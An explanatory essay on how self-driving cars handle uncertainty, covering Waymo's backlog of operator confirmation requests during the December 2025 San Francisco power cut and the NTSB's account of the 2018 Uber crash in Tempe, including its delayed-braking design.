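When a car is uncertain, it can request help from a person instead of braking. Many Waymo cars did so at once during the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and traffic lights went dark across major streets. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed.

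The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests to Waymo caused a backlog, according to a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Some responses came late. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

A confirmation request is a false alarm if the car's original plan was right and the operator approves it. Given how many dark signals the cars crossed, many of the requests may have been false alarms. But calculating the false-alarm rate would require the number of requests and the number of times an operator changed the plan.

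Requests that arrive all at once cause a problem that doesn't show up in the average rate. In a hypothetical example, ten operators who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute.

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| New requests per minute | 5 | 30 |
| Requests answered per minute | 5 | 20 |
| Requests waiting after 30 minutes | almost none | 300 |
| Wait for a new request | usually none | 15 minutes |

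The same team handles the ordinary day easily, but during the power cut the queue grows by ten requests every minute. Reducing new requests by a third would stop it from growing. In real traffic, delays can also cause further delays, because a waiting car may block others. The Stanford commentary notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so operators might have to move particular cars first to clear the jam.

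The retention curve of Malinin and colleagues treats every prediction handed to a human as if it were immediately correct. That is a reasonable approximation when requests for help are rare and independent, but not when one event makes a whole fleet uncertain. An evaluation of a flag that triggers requests for human help should therefore include the largest number of simultaneous requests as well as the average.

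Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. The company then planned an update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". The update gives them information about regional power outages, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This is better than raising the threshold for requests, because a car with this information can distinguish a citywide outage from a single broken signal. The car could still miss a dangerous intersection if the update suppresses a request that an operator would have refused.

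As part of its Cruise investigation, NHTSA reviewed cases of immobilized vehicles and found no crashes or injuries. It noted that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and how visible it is. A car stranded on a quiet street mainly causes delay, but one stranded on a freeway could be dangerous.

### One second in Tempe

Limiting false alarms can delay a response. The clearest official account of this concerns the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the car's predictions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

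| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
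| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross.

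The changing labels were a sign of trouble, however confident the software was in each one. If it had assigned a high probability to "vehicle" and then to "bicycle", the entropy would have been low both times, and a monitor would have detected the inconsistency only by comparing successive classifications. The NTSB report gives no uncertainty scores, so it doesn't show whether a conventional uncertainty warning would have been triggered.

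At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It then began "action suppression", holding back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

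The car traveled about 19 m during that second. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed the software not to brake at the maximum allowed force when that could no longer prevent a collision, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The operator began steering 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

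The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", because false alarms are expected in a system under development. It objected more strongly to the lack of other safeguards. It thought that combining the delay with the decision not to brake hard when braking could only lessen an impact could reduce safety. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other.

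A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the delay alone would have changed little. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact, and it would have needed about 27 m to stop if it braked at a constant 7 m/s². Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could increase, so even if the car had braked as hard as the software allowed from the start of the delay, it would still have been traveling above 30 mph at impact. Because a collision was already unavoidable by Uber's criteria, the software would probably have chosen the gradual slowdown anyway.

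This calculation treats the woman as standing still at the point of impact, but slowing the car even a little would have given her more time to get out of its path. Volvo simulated its standard emergency braking with ideal sensors and 20 variations of her movement. The system braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations it avoided the collision because the slower car gave her time to pass, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph.

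The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than the delay, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to distraction by her phone and cited Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive operator could have stopped in time by braking fully within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. Uber's design relied on the operator to catch hazards the software missed and to act during the delay.

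Uber later removed the delay, let the brakes engage more abruptly and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also changed the predictor to keep an object's previous positions when the object was reclassified and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software correctly predicted the woman's path 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it and avoided the collision. The better forecast gained far more time than the one second saved by removing the delay.

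Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, whereas it had tested at up to 45 mph before the crash. At 25 mph, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph, so the software can wait for a hazard to become clearer before it has to brake hard.
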